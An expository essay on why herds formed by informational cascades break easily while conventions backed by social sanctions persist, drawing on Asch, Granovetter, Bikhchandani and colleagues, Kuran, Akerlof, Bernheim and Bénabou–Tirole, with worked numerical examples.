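# Why conventions backed by social sanctions are harder to overturn than herds

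## Why people act alike, and what makes agreement robust

Conformity is the tendency of people in a group to act, dress, speak or vote like those around them. Psychologists were studying it in the laboratory by the 1930s, and economists later built formal models of it. Much of the economic work concerns why some shared habits vanish within a season while others last for generations despite complaints. One influential explanation traces the difference to people's reasons for conforming. Their agreement should break easily if they copy one another because others seem to know something, but it should last if they conform because they would suffer for standing apart.

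Two everyday cases show the difference. A visitor to a new town sees two restaurants, one empty and one with a queue, and joins the queue because the people in it may know something about the food. Nobody would mind if the visitor chose the empty restaurant, and hearing from a local that the busy one has lost its good cook would probably be enough to change the visitor's mind. In the second case, everyone in an office wears a tie, though almost everyone dislikes it. They do so because going without one would draw remarks or count against them at the next promotion, not because they take their colleagues' ties as evidence that ties are comfortable. Telling them that ties are uncomfortable would change nothing, since they already know.

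### Five explanations of uniform behaviour

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) begins with four explanations that earlier writers had offered for uniform behaviour. The first is sanctions on deviants, meaning any penalty that others impose on a person for deviating, from disapproval to prison. The second is the benefit of matching what others do. A driver, for example, has reason to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else even without the threat of punishment. The third is a taste for conformity: people may feel uncomfortable being different even if nobody penalises them for it. The paper's example is bell-bottom jeans. The fourth is communication, in which people who chose early tell later ones what they learned. If communication is honest and free, the group should converge on the right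 choice, so communication cannot explain why whole groups so often settle on a wrong one.

They added a fifth explanation, the informational cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own information and follows those who chose earlier. The resulting uniform behaviour, called a herd, doesn't require a penalty for deviating, a gain from matching others or a wish to fit in.

Real customs seldom have a single cause. In a later review with Omer Tamuz, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, the same economists wrote that most applications combine information with rewards, punishments and externalities (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). The visitor may also feel foolish eating alone in an empty dining room, and a new employee may take the ties as a clue to what clients expect. The five explanations are therefore better for classifying people's reasons than for classifying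 customs.

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes another distinction that matters for durability, between conventions and social norms. Traffic rules and etiquette, which Bicchieri calls conventions, don't conflict with self-interest, because each person mostly wants to do what the others do. Social norms often require people to give something up, and people comply if they expect enough others to comply too. Any penalties for breaking these norms are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism. The tie rule resembles a social norm in this sense, because the employees would stop wearing ties if they could all stop together, whereas drivers have no standing wish to switch sides of the road.

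### Public and private judgement

The economist Timur Kuran supplied terms for the gap between what the employees want and what they show. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference as the one they convey to others. Preference falsification means showing a public preference that differs from the private one because of social pressure. A secret ballot separates the two everyday cases quite well. The employees would vote to drop the tie, but the visitor would still pick the busy restaurant, because the queue has changed the visitor's mind about the food.

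The psychologist Solomon Asch produced the best-known evidence that the two kinds of judgement can differ. In the main experiment of *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch 1956), a male student joined a group of usually seven to nine others and said aloud which of three lines matched another in length. The task was easy, and 37 control subjects who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's erred less than 1 per cent of the time. But the others in the group were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously named a line that was wrong by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and the real subject answered last but one. Across 123 subjects, 36.8 per cent of the answers on those trials were wrong, but individuals varied widely. About a quarter of the men never gave in, and slightly more than a quarter erred on eight or more of the 12 trials.

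Asch then had fourteen further subjects arrive "late", hear the majority call out the same wrong answers, and write their own on paper. Errors fell by about two thirds, to 12.5 per cent. On trials where the majority chose the worst of the three lines, 81 per cent of the errors in the public version repeated that choice, but no subject repeated it in the written version. Subjects heard the majority give the same answers in both versions, so most of the yielding seems to have come from having to disagree aloud.

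Fourteen people is a small group, and the experiment compared different men rather than two answers from the same man. The written answers were also not fully private. All but one of the writers assumed that the experimenter would check their answers against the majority's, so some of the remaining errors may still reflect embarrassment. According to a Macmillan textbook chapter, *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, conformity in such experiments declined somewhat in North America after the 1950s but remained considerable wherever researchers ran them.

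Asch had described the procedure in print by 1951, and two New York University psychologists, Deutsch and Gerard, used it to separate the motives in their 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined informational influence as accepting what another person says as evidence about reality. They defined normative influence as influence to conform with another's positive expectations, which bring approval when met and alienation when disappointed. The queue exerts informational influence and the tie rule exerts normative influence.

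Deutsch and Gerard's subjects faced 24 judgements on which everyone else was wrong. Those who sat face to face with the others averaged 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. Those who answered anonymously, by pressing buttons behind partitions, averaged 5.92. In another version with partitions, Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the members of the five most accurate groups. But subjects in this version averaged 12.47 errors, and seven of the 15 mentioned unprompted that they had felt an obligation to the others. Normative pressure can evidently affect people even when their answers are anonymous.

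The partitions reduced errors by about a sixth, whereas writing answers privately in Asch's experiment reduced them by about two thirds. One likely reason is that the subjects behind partitions believed their answers lit up on everyone's panel, while Asch's subjects kept theirs from the group. Many subjects behind partitions also didn't understand that they were anonymous. The 5.92 errors are therefore a poor measure of purely informational influence, though Deutsch and Gerard were probably right that some was present. Their subjects followed the others more often when they had to judge the lines from memory, as one would expect if people rely on others' answers when they doubt their own.

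According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a real change of opinion. People who conform only to be accepted can keep their old opinion, which gives them a reason to defect once the penalty for defecting becomes small.

### Thresholds and tipping points

Whether people defect depends on what they expect of one another. A conformity equilibrium is a state in which each person conforms because enough others do, so that nobody gains by defecting alone. A convention is a lasting pattern of behaviour that is a conformity equilibrium. This definition is broader than Bicchieri's because it includes patterns sustained by sanctions, as most of the conventions relevant here are.

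The sociologist Mark Granovetter provided a simple way to analyse such states in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Using a riot as his running example, he defined a person's threshold as the share of the group they must see join before they join too. For dissent, the threshold is the share of the group that must be visibly dissenting before a given person will dissent openly. It combines everything that affects the choice, so a timid person who hates the tie and a bold person who hardly minds it can have the same threshold.

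Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r of the group dissents today, F(r) will dissent tomorrow, and the group is in equilibrium when F(r) = r.

Suppose the office has 100 employees, who each decide whether to wear a tie based on how many people they saw without one the day before. Two of them will go without a tie if they saw at least 16 such people, two more if they saw at least 17, and so on up to a threshold of 55. That accounts for 80 people. The other 20 will always wear a tie. If everyone wears a tie today, everyone will tomorrow, so universal tie-wearing is an equilibrium. Now suppose 29 people come without ties because of a heatwave. Only 28 employees have a threshold of 29 or lower, so 28 come without a tie the next day, then 26, 22, 14 and finally none. If 31 people had come without ties during the heatwave, the number would have risen to 32,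 34, 38, 46, 62 and 80, and stayed there.

If exactly 30 people dissented one day, 30 would dissent the next, so 30 is also an equilibrium. It is unstable, because any departure from it doubles daily until the office reaches 0 or 80. Thirty is the tipping point, above which dissent grows by itself and below which it dies out. The equilibria at 0 and 80 are stable, because the office returns to them after small departures. The same 100 people with the same tastes can thus end up with either dress code.

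Next suppose that a milder manager takes over and every threshold at or below 55 falls by 15. The lowest is now 1, and everyone still wears a tie. But if a single employee forgets a tie one day, two will go without one the next day, then four, eight, 16, 32, 64 and 80 on the days after that. Before anyone forgot, a visitor would have seen no difference between the robust dress code and the fragile one.

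### Kinds of small shock

A pattern is robust if small shocks leave it in place and fragile if they can overturn it, so the classification depends on which shocks count as small. Four kinds of small shock recur in this literature, and their effects vary by pattern.

In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed changes in public information, such as medical findings on smoking and oat bran. News about the merits of a choice affects whether people join the queue but has little effect on whether they wear the tie. News about other people may have more effect on tie-wearing. Employees would learn nothing new about ties from a leaked staff survey showing that 90 per cent of the office hates them, but many might then expect others to stop wearing one if they did.

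The number of visible dissenters can also change without any change in what people want or the penalties they face for dissent, as happened in the heatwave. A change in penalties affects behavior by changing people's thresholds, as happened under the milder manager.

Changes in private preferences also move thresholds, and Granovetter showed that even a small change can alter the outcome. Suppose that in a crowd of 100, one person will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person whose threshold is one is replaced by somebody whose threshold is two, only the first person riots. But the effect depends on the group's current state. In the tie-wearing office under the old manager, replacing one person in the same way would have made no noticeable difference. Kuran likewise treats private preferences,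 expectations about the size of the opposition, and the rewards and penalties for taking sides as separate sources of disturbance.

### The claim of 1992 and the three positions

Bikhchandani and colleagues held that sanctions, payoffs from matching others and a taste for conformity tend to produce "a rigid conformity that cannot be broken by small shocks", and that this conformity grows more robust the longer the bandwagon runs. They reasoned that under any of these three mechanisms, a small shock has a large effect only if people happen to be close to switching. Unlike these mechanisms, a cascade itself brings people close to switching, because it forms on very little information, which a little more can outweigh.

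That paper groups Kuran with theorists who explain rigid conformity. A footnote cites the 1989 article, alongside work by George Akerlof, James Coleman and others, as an example of the theory that sanctions produce uniform behaviour. A later footnote adds the qualification that sanctioned behaviour in Kuran's model can be sensitive to small shifts for specific parameter values. The importance of this exception depends on how often real societies have such values, and the paper's own examples of fragility leave this in doubt. They include the acceptance of unmarried couples living together, which had been a scandal in the 1950s, and the rejection of communism in Eastern Europe. People in both cases had faced penalties for deviating, severe ones under communism, so the examples fit a theory of weakening sanctions at least as well as a theory of herds.

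According to the herd view, agreement based on copying is fragile because it rests on little information, however many people have joined it. According to the sanctions view, a convention survives small shocks because penalties and the wish to conform make anyone who deviates alone worse off. Kuran argues that sanctions also make people hide their dissent, so an order can look unshakeable when a small increase in open opposition would bring it down.

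## The herd view: agreement based on little information breaks easily

The argument that herds are fragile begins with a calculation that Bikhchandani and colleagues published in 1992. It applies to any behaviour that people adopt or reject one after another, such as planting a new seed in a farming village. The new seed is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer runs a small private trial, which identifies the better seed 70 per cent of the time. The farmers then decide in a fixed order, seeing what earlier farmers chose but not how their trials came out. A farmer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. Nobody's harvest depends on what the neighbours plant, and nobody minds if a farmer plants something different.

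### The first three farmers

The first farmer has only a trial to go on, so they adopt after a good result and reject after a bad one. Everyone else can infer the result from that choice.

Suppose the first farmer adopts. If the second farmer's trial also went well, the second farmer adopts too. If it went badly, the two results cancel out and the second farmer tosses a coin. The second farmer's adoption is therefore weaker evidence than the first's, because it may have been decided by the coin toss.

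A third farmer who sees two adoptions can work out how likely the new seed is to be better. If it is better, the first farmer adopts with probability 0.7 and the second follows with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85, so both adopt with probability 0.595. If it is worse, both adopt with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. The two cases were equally likely at the start, so the probability that the new seed is better is now 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 per cent.

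A bad result in the third farmer's own trial lowers this probability to (0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7), or about 57 per cent. That is still more than half, so the third farmer adopts anyway. For trials of accuracy p, the probability is (p + 1)/3, according to Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the 1992 paper. This is more than half whenever p is, so two adoptions always outweigh one bad trial.

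| First two choices | Third farmer's trial | Probability that the new seed is better | Third farmer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | Good | 88% | Adopt |
| Both adopt | Bad | 57% | Adopt |
| One adopts, one rejects | Good | 70% | Adopt |
| One adopts, one rejects | Bad | 30% | Reject |
| Both reject | Good | 43% | Reject |
| Both reject | Bad | 12% | Reject |

If the first two farmers choose differently, their trials must have come out differently, so the third farmer is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins as soon as one choice leads the other by two. If each trial has a chance p of being right, the chance that no cascade has begun after an even number n of farmers is (p − p²)^(n/2). When p is 70 per cent, that is 21 per cent after two farmers, about 4 per cent after four and less than 0.05 per cent after ten.

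### Why later followers add nothing

The fourth farmer knows that the third would have adopted the new seed regardless of the trial's result, so the third adoption adds no information. The fourth farmer therefore faces the same evidence as the third and makes the same choice, as does every later farmer. The probability that the new seed is better stays at 75 per cent even after a million more adoptions.

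Those million adoptions reflect only about one and a third trials' worth of evidence, one from the first farmer and about a third of one from the second, whose choice is less informative because of the coin toss. If the farmers could see one another's results, enough bad trials would end even a long run of adoptions. When they see only choices, the order of the first few results determines whether the village adopts. Two good results followed by two bad ones lead the whole village to adopt, while the same four results in the opposite order lead it to reject.

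A cascade always settles near the point of indifference. Public evidence accumulates only while people still act on their own information. They stop doing so once it outweighs a single private signal, and it cannot exceed that threshold by much because the last informative choice added at most one signal's worth of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this result "precarious stability" in their 2021 review.

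Copying also often leads to the wrong choice. If each trial is right with probability p, the chance of a wrong cascade is (2 − p)(1 − p) / (2(p² − p + 1)), or about 25 per cent in the village. It falls to 6 per cent if trials are right 90 per cent of the time and rises to nearly 49 per cent if they are right only 51 per cent of the time. Farmers who ignored their neighbours would choose wrongly 30 per cent of the time, so copying helps only a little. If the farmers could see all the trial results, a large village would almost certainly choose correctly.

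### Banerjee's restaurants

The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently reached similar conclusions in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). He imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first.

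The first person, whose signal favors A, goes to A. The second person's signal favors B and cancels out the first person's, which leaves only A's slight initial advantage, so the second person goes to A too. The third person learns nothing from that choice and does the same. All 100 end up at A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have known of two signals for B and one for A, and everyone else would have gone to B. The second person has no reason to consider this harm to later people, which Banerjee called the "herd externality".

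Unlike the village example, Banerjee's formal model has infinitely many options, only one of which pays anything, and some people have no signal. A third person with a signal of their own still follows the first two if both made the same informed choice. However large the population, there remains some chance that nobody finds the right option. People who did not yet know their place in the order might therefore all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

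Banerjee was mainly interested in this waste of information and in how the crowd's location depends on luck in the first few signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues focused more on how easily a crowd moves once it has formed, which Banerjee's restaurant example also illustrates. The herd at A exists only because of an initial advantage of 51 to 49, so a newspaper review that favoured B and was right 52 per cent of the time would be enough to make people's choices depend on their own signals again.

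### How a weak public signal breaks a herd

Suppose the whole village has adopted the new seed, and a farming magazine reports a trial that went badly. Everyone knows that such reports are right only 57 per cent of the time, so the report is much weaker evidence than any farmer's own trial. It lowers the probability that the new seed is better from 75 per cent to just under 70. A farmer whose own trial went badly now puts the probability slightly below one half and rejects the seed, while a farmer whose trial went well still adopts it. The cascade has broken because choices depend on private information again.

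The report has to be right slightly more than (p + 1)/3 of the time, which is always less than p. It only needs to offset the second farmer's adoption, since that was the last choice to carry information. The number of people who followed doesn't affect this threshold.

The report can be weaker than a single farmer's trial only because undecided farmers flip a coin. If they followed their own trials instead, two adoptions would prove that both trials had gone well. The probability that the new seed is better would then be 84 per cent, and only a report at least as accurate as a farmer's own trial could break the cascade. Both versions are fragile by the 2021 review's definition, because a public signal as informative as one person's private signal could break the cascade, even after a million farmers had joined it.

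A herd that breaks does not always reverse. If the next farmer after the magazine report has had a good trial, that farmer adopts the new seed and the cascade resumes on firmer evidence than before. Across all possible sequences, the village ends up rejecting the seed 62 per cent of the time if it is worse, but only 11 per cent of the time if it is better. One weak report is therefore much more likely to overturn a mistaken herd than a correct one.

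Repeated reports are more likely to lead people to the right choice. In one of the 1992 paper's calculations, where private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there are no public signals. This rises to 0.86 with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people and to 0.98 with ten. *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) adds that the effect of a disclosure can depend on the number of possible states of the world. In the standard model with two states, a disclosure that leaves both possible doesn't change whether people eventually learn the truth. With more than two, a single disclosure can sometimes move beliefs from a region where everyone herds to one where learning continues to the end.

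Even a rumour of change can break a herd. In another example from 1992, each person's signal is right 90 per cent of the time, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the better option changes after the hundredth person. This possibility makes person 101 act on their own signal instead of following the herd. The group then switches to the other option with a probability of more than 9 per cent, nearly twice the probability that the better option has changed.

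Public information can also do harm. If, before anyone chose, the magazine had published a report that was right 71 per cent of the time, every farmer would have followed it, and the village would have chosen correctly 71 per cent of the time rather than 75. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who can pay for a public test and earn a bounty if it proves that one particular state of the world is the true one. In one version of the model, testing eliminates wrong cascades when that state is false but makes them more likely when it is true, because the test can fail to prove it and so lead later people to abandon the correct choice.

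The real cases in the 1992 paper are less clear than its arithmetic. In a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers, the share planting a hybrid variety rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. They had presumably tried it themselves, so the drop looks more like learning from experience than like a herd reversing because of a weak signal.

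Tonsillectomy fits the idea of a herd better. In 1938, surgeons in some English regions removed tonsils half as often as the national average and in others three times as often, and researchers could link the variation only to differences in medical opinion. Doctors performed the operation routinely for decades, which is compatible with the model because a cascade lasts forever if nothing disturbs it. A pattern's long life is therefore not evidence that it would withstand a shock.

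### Stronger signals and finer choices

In the model, people choose from only a few options. If farmers could sow any share of their land with the new seed, the share would reveal how their trials had gone, and public evidence would keep growing. Adding a few options may not prevent herding, though. The 2021 review finds that when signals are right 51 per cent of the time, expanding the number of options from three to 49 brings no improvement, because people still herd on a middle option.

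A more serious limit is that the farmers' trials were all equally accurate, so a lead of two could outweigh any of them. Smith and Sørensen's *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000) analyses a more general model in which signals can vary in strength. If there is no limit to how strong a signal can be, some people will always have enough evidence to go against the crowd, so cascades never start and the group eventually settles on the right choice. People still come to act alike, but each further adoption carries a little information, because the person might have had a strong reason to refuse.

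A herd of this kind can become hard to sway with weak news yet remain sensitive to a single dissenter. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* contain worked examples from which the difference can be calculated. Suppose that trials range from worthless to almost conclusive, that a farmer gains as much from a correct adoption as they lose from a mistaken one, and that the village is already 99 per cent sure the new seed is better. A bad report with an accuracy of 57 per cent lowers this only to 98.7 per cent, but if one farmer rejects the seed, it falls to about 33 per cent. A farmer would reject the seed about once in 10,000 choices if it were better and about once in 50 if it were worse, so the others infer that this farmer has seen strong evidence against it.

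The others react this way only if they take the dissenter seriously. If one farmer in a hundred rejects new seeds whatever the evidence, the same rejection lowers the probability only from 99 to 97 per cent, because it probably came from such a farmer. A herd can therefore survive informed dissent if its members know that a few people always dissent.

If signals vary in strength but only up to a limit, herds become fragile again. In another example from the notes, the probability that adopting is right approaches but never reaches 60 per cent as more people adopt. A single contrary choice brings it back to about 50 per cent, however many people adopted before.

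It is hard to tell which of these cases applies in practice because, as the 2021 review points out, no data could distinguish a world where extremely convincing signals are very rare from one where they don't exist. The review also notes that if private information takes even a little money or effort to acquire, people eventually stop acquiring it, and learning ends even where strong signals would have been available. Once a herd of farmers stops running trials, its choice rests on little more evidence after a thousand seasons than after ten.

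Smith and Sørensen also allowed people to want different things, and found that learning can then stop without any herd. The lecture notes illustrate this with Texas drivers, 70 per cent of whom are going to Houston and 30 per cent to Dallas. Each of two roads suits one destination, but the drivers don't know which. Their beliefs can settle at a point where each road's share of traffic would be the same whichever destination it suits. Newcomers then learn nothing from the traffic and rely on their own signals indefinitely. The herd view therefore applies best where people want the same thing and differ only in their information.

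### Experts who arrive late

Someone with better information can also break a cascade. In the village, the collective evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, so a late farmer whose trials are right 80 per cent of the time will follow their own result. If that farmer rejects the seed, others who know how accurate those trials are put the probability that the seed is better at 43 per cent and start using their own trials again.

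But if the expert's trial goes well and the expert adopts, the probability rises to 92 per cent, and a contrary report would then have to be right more than 84 per cent of the time to break the cascade. An expert who could have refused makes a herd more robust by joining it, while ordinary followers do not, however many join.

Bikhchandani and colleagues doubted that well-informed people would usually decide late. Everyone has a reason to wait and learn from others, but those with the best information lose least by going first. If the first farmer's trial is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, the second farmer follows the first, and so does the rest of the village. This herd relies on one person's trial, and a contrary report that is only 52 per cent accurate would break it. Some institutions avoid this by reversing the order. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of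 ancient Israel, judges voted from most junior to most senior, so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones.

### People who act on their own information

Laboratory experiments have found that some people follow their own information when a perfectly rational person would copy others. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) asked how many of these "revealers", whose choices reveal their own information, it takes to prevent lasting mistakes. Revealers don't announce themselves, but everyone knows how common they are at each point in the sequence.

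In a herd, others can notice revealers only when their signals disagree with it. Most signals are correct, so dissenters appear more often when the herd is wrong. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of revealers dissent from a wrong herd but only 30 per cent dissent from a right one. Later people can eventually tell whether the herd is right or wrong by counting dissenters.

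Revealers sometimes make mistakes, so the group's error rate can approach zero only if revealers become steadily rarer. But if they become rare too quickly, there will be only a finite number of them, and a wrong herd may continue after the last one. Peres and colleagues proved that the best policy is for the person in position t to be a revealer with probability c/t, where c is a constant that depends on the accuracy of the signals. The chance of error then also falls in proportion to 1/t. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time, their formula gives a revealing rate of about 24/t and an error rate of about 7/t for large t, so the ten-thousandth person would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. People who give their own signals only somewhat too much weight cannot replace revealers, because they too follow the crowd once it is large enough.

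This result supports the claim that a few independent people can break a wrong herd, but it undermines the claim that later followers add nothing. Suppose one farmer in a hundred always acts on their own trial. Among 1,000 followers, about seven would dissent on average if the herd were wrong, and three if it were right. If nobody dissents, the probability that the new seed is better rises from 75 per cent to more than 99 per cent. A contrary report would then need an accuracy of nearly 99 per cent to break the cascade. The length of a herd is uninformative only if everyone in it would have followed regardless. Unanimity becomes strong evidence once people believe that some of their neighbours would have dissented given a reason.

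## The sanctions view: penalties on deviants protect a convention

A farmer in the village who learns something new can act on it without being penalized by others. The sanctions view concerns groups in which people care how others behave. Suppose everyone would privately gain 1 unit by breaking a convention, but anyone who breaks it suffers a penalty of 4 units times the share of the group that still conforms. If half the group conforms, a deviant gains 1 unit and loses 2.

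Deviating is therefore worthwhile only when fewer than 25 per cent of the group conform. Above that level each person does best to conform, even though everyone would be better off if the convention disappeared. The net loss from deviating alone is 0.2 when 30 per cent conform, 1 when half do and 3 when everyone does. Such a convention strengthens as it spreads because each new conformer raises the penalty that the next deviant would face, whereas the millionth farmer in a cascade adds no evidence in favour of the new seed.

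Small shocks have little effect on a group in which everyone conforms. As with the office ties, people keep conforming even after learning that the convention is pointless. If the private gain from deviating rises from 1 to 1.2, the tipping point moves only from 25 to 30 per cent conforming. For deviating alone to be worthwhile, the gain would have to quadruple or the penalties fall by three quarters. When only 30 per cent conform, however, a gain just above 1.2 is enough, and so is a cut in penalties of slightly more than a sixth. Bikhchandani and colleagues allowed for this exception in 1992, when people happen to be close to switching.

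In the example, their claim that such conformity grows more robust with time holds only while new people are joining. Once everyone conforms, the penalty for deviating stays at 3 however long the convention lasts. *Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2024) gives a reason why age might also matter. People in Orzach's model want to match their peers' preferences but have to learn them from their peers' public choices. Each further choice makes them surer of what their peers prefer, which increases their desire to conform.

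### Why anyone bothers to punish

Anyone who penalises a deviant can lose time, get into a quarrel or lose a useful business partner, so each person would rather leave it to others. If everyone did, deviants would go unpunished and the convention would lose its protection.

*Creating and Enforcing Norms* lists several penalties that need no punisher, including a crash from driving on the wrong side of the road and guilt instilled by upbringing. Other penalties require someone to act. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) reports that laboratory experiments suggest people will pay to punish norm-breakers even as third parties, though researchers still disagree about their motives. *Norms in Law and Economics* points out that punishment can itself be a convention. If people shun anyone who fails to shun a deviant, everyone has a reason to join in, including those who privately disagree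 with the rule.

The number of people willing to punish deviants may depend on how many people conform. Acemoglu and Jackson (2018), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, model laws that rely on private citizens to report offenders. As more people break the law, fewer report it, which makes breaking it safer and leads more people to break it. This supports the assumption that penalties grow with conformity, but it also shows that a convention depends on people who punish as well as people who conform. If only a quarter of the conformers in the example were willing to punish, the penalty at full conformity would be 1 instead of 4, just enough to cancel the gain from deviating.

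### Akerlof's theory of social custom

Imposing a loss of reputation takes no effort, because people only have to think less of somebody. George Akerlof based a theory of customs that cost people money to obey on this penalty, in *A theory of social custom, of which unemployment may be one consequence* (1980). He began with a reason to expect such customs to die out. Even if everyone believes in a custom, a few people with unusual tastes will break it for the gain. If disobedience seems less serious as it becomes more common, parents become less likely to pass on the values behind the custom. Fewer people then believe in the custom, more disobey it, and it eventually disappears.

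A simple numerical example shows how a custom can erode when reputation does not protect it. The share of each generation that believes in the custom equals the share of the previous generation that obeyed it. One person in ten has unusual tastes and always disobeys, while the rest obey only if they believe. If everyone in the first generation believes, obedience starts at 90 per cent, falls to 81 and then 73, and is below half by the seventh generation.

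Sanctions add a loss of reputation for disobeying, equal to 4 times the share of people who believe in the custom. Disobeying brings a gain of 3 to the 10 per cent of people with unusual tastes and 1 to everyone else. When everyone believes, the loss is 4, so everyone obeys and belief stays universal. If a scandal cuts belief to 70 per cent, the loss falls to 2.8. People with unusual tastes start to disobey, but the other 90 per cent still obey, whether or not they believe. The next generation grows up seeing 90 per cent obedience, so belief recovers to 90 per cent, the loss rises to 3.6, and everyone obeys again. The custom dies out only if belief falls below 25 per cent, because the loss is then less than 1 and unbelievers no longer have enough reason to obey.

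This agrees with Akerlof's conclusions that a custom can persist without erosion even if it is bad for the individual, and that the same society can have more than one lasting state. It also suggests that the duration of a shock matters. If the penalty depends on yesterday's behaviour, as in the first example, a single day on which four fifths of the group deviate is enough to end the convention. But if it depends on beliefs that change over a generation, everyone can deviate for a week and face nearly the same penalty the week after.

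Akerlof applied the idea mainly to wages, using it to explain involuntary unemployment. An employer could save money by hiring unemployed people willing to work for less than the customary fair wage, but would lose reputation by doing so. The fair wage therefore stays above the level at which everyone who wants a job can find one.

### Bernheim's theory of conformity

Akerlof assumed that reputation drops abruptly when someone departs even slightly from the custom. Patel and Cartwright (2009), in *Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs*, object that this assumption builds conformity into the model rather than explaining it. In *A Theory of Conformity* (1994), the economist Douglas Bernheim had already derived the drop. People in his model care about their status as well as the direct benefits of what they do. Their status depends on what others think of their tastes, which others can only infer from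 their actions. People with different tastes act differently when status matters little, but many of them adopt one rigid standard when it matters enough.

Patel and Cartwright give a numerical example. Workers' ideal working days are spread evenly between 0 and 20 hours, and a worker's satisfaction falls by the square of the difference between the hours worked and the ideal. Colleagues most admire people whose ideal is 10 hours. They regard those who want to work less as lazy and those who want to work more as neglectful of their families, so esteem falls by the square of the difference between a worker's ideal and 10 hours. All workers give esteem the same weight.

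With a weight of 0.25, people with different tastes work different hours. Someone whose ideal is 5 hours works 6.5 to look more industrious, but colleagues still correctly infer that the ideal is 5. With a weight of 1.25, in one equilibrium, everyone whose ideal is at least 2 hours works exactly 10.5.

A worker in that equilibrium who would prefer a nine-hour day would gain 2.25 by going home after nine hours. But nobody else works nine hours, so colleagues have to guess what sort of person would. If they guess that it is the laziest kind of person who normally conforms, someone with an ideal of 2 hours, the worker's payoff from esteem falls from −35 to −80, a loss of 45. Leaving only a few minutes early would prompt the same guess and lose the worker just as much esteem, so the penalty is abrupt even though esteem varies smoothly with what colleagues believe.

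The standard need not match the most admired taste, which is 10 hours here, and many other standards could have emerged. Bernheim's theory can therefore explain norms that most people dislike. No one has to agree to punish deviants, because the penalty consists of what others conclude about them.

This kind of conformity can weaken if people come to care less about status or interpret deviations differently. Patel and Cartwright examine "naive" observers, who assume that a person who works nine hours simply likes to work nine hours. If all the colleagues were naive, the worker would lose only about 0.9 in esteem by leaving after nine hours, less than the 2.25 saved. They find that naive observers make conformity less likely to emerge and reduce the range of possible norms. Bernheim's model produces fads as well as customs, so concern for status does not guarantee that a pattern will last.

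### Whether penalties grow as more people conform

If the penalty for deviating is a bad inference about the deviant, its size depends on who else deviates. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, study this for actions that cost the individual something and benefit others, such as paying taxes. People differ in public spirit, written v, and those above some cutoff v* comply. The social pressure to comply is

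Δ(v*) = μ [E(v | v ≥ v*) − E(v | v < v*)],

where E stands for an average and μ for how much people care about their image. The pressure is thus proportional to the gap between the average public spirit of those who comply and that of those who do not. Honour is what a person gains by being in the better group, and stigma is what a person loses by being in the worse one.

As compliance spreads, less public-spirited people start to comply, so honour declines. The people who still refuse are increasingly the worst, so stigma grows. If public spirit follows a bell curve and μ is 1, the formula gives these values in standard deviations from the population average:

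| Share who comply | Honour | Stigma | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.42 | 0.05 | 2.47 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| 98% | 0.05 | 2.42 | 2.47 |

The pressure is weakest when half the population complies, because either choice then reveals little about a person. Bénabou and Tirole call such behaviour "modal". They call it "respectable" when all but the worst people do it, like refraining from mistreating one's family, and "admirable" when only the best do, like giving a kidney to a stranger. Pressure rises with compliance only when the behaviour is respectable. An established convention usually falls into this range, so the sanctions view still holds for the cases that matter most to it. But as conformity rises from 50 to 98 per cent, the pressure rises by only about half in the bell-curve case, whereas the penalty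 nearly doubles in the penalty example.

Pressure that rises with compliance doesn't always create a tipping point, either. The people in the penalty example are all alike, so they all switch at the same point. When people differ and care only moderately about their image, Bénabou and Tirole's model has a single equilibrium. A shock can then change compliance temporarily, but it cannot move the group to a different lasting state.

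A study of British local taxes by Besley, Jensen and Persson, which Bénabou and Tirole discuss, provides some evidence. About 97 per cent of people paid before the government replaced a property-based tax with a very unpopular poll tax in 1990. Evasion then rose to about 15 per cent. The government returned to a property-based tax in 1993, but evasion fell slowly and was still above its original level in 2009. Councils where it had risen most remained less compliant than the others throughout. The norm of paying was robust, since most people kept to it and compliance gradually recovered, but three years of an unpopular tax weakened it for at least 16 more.

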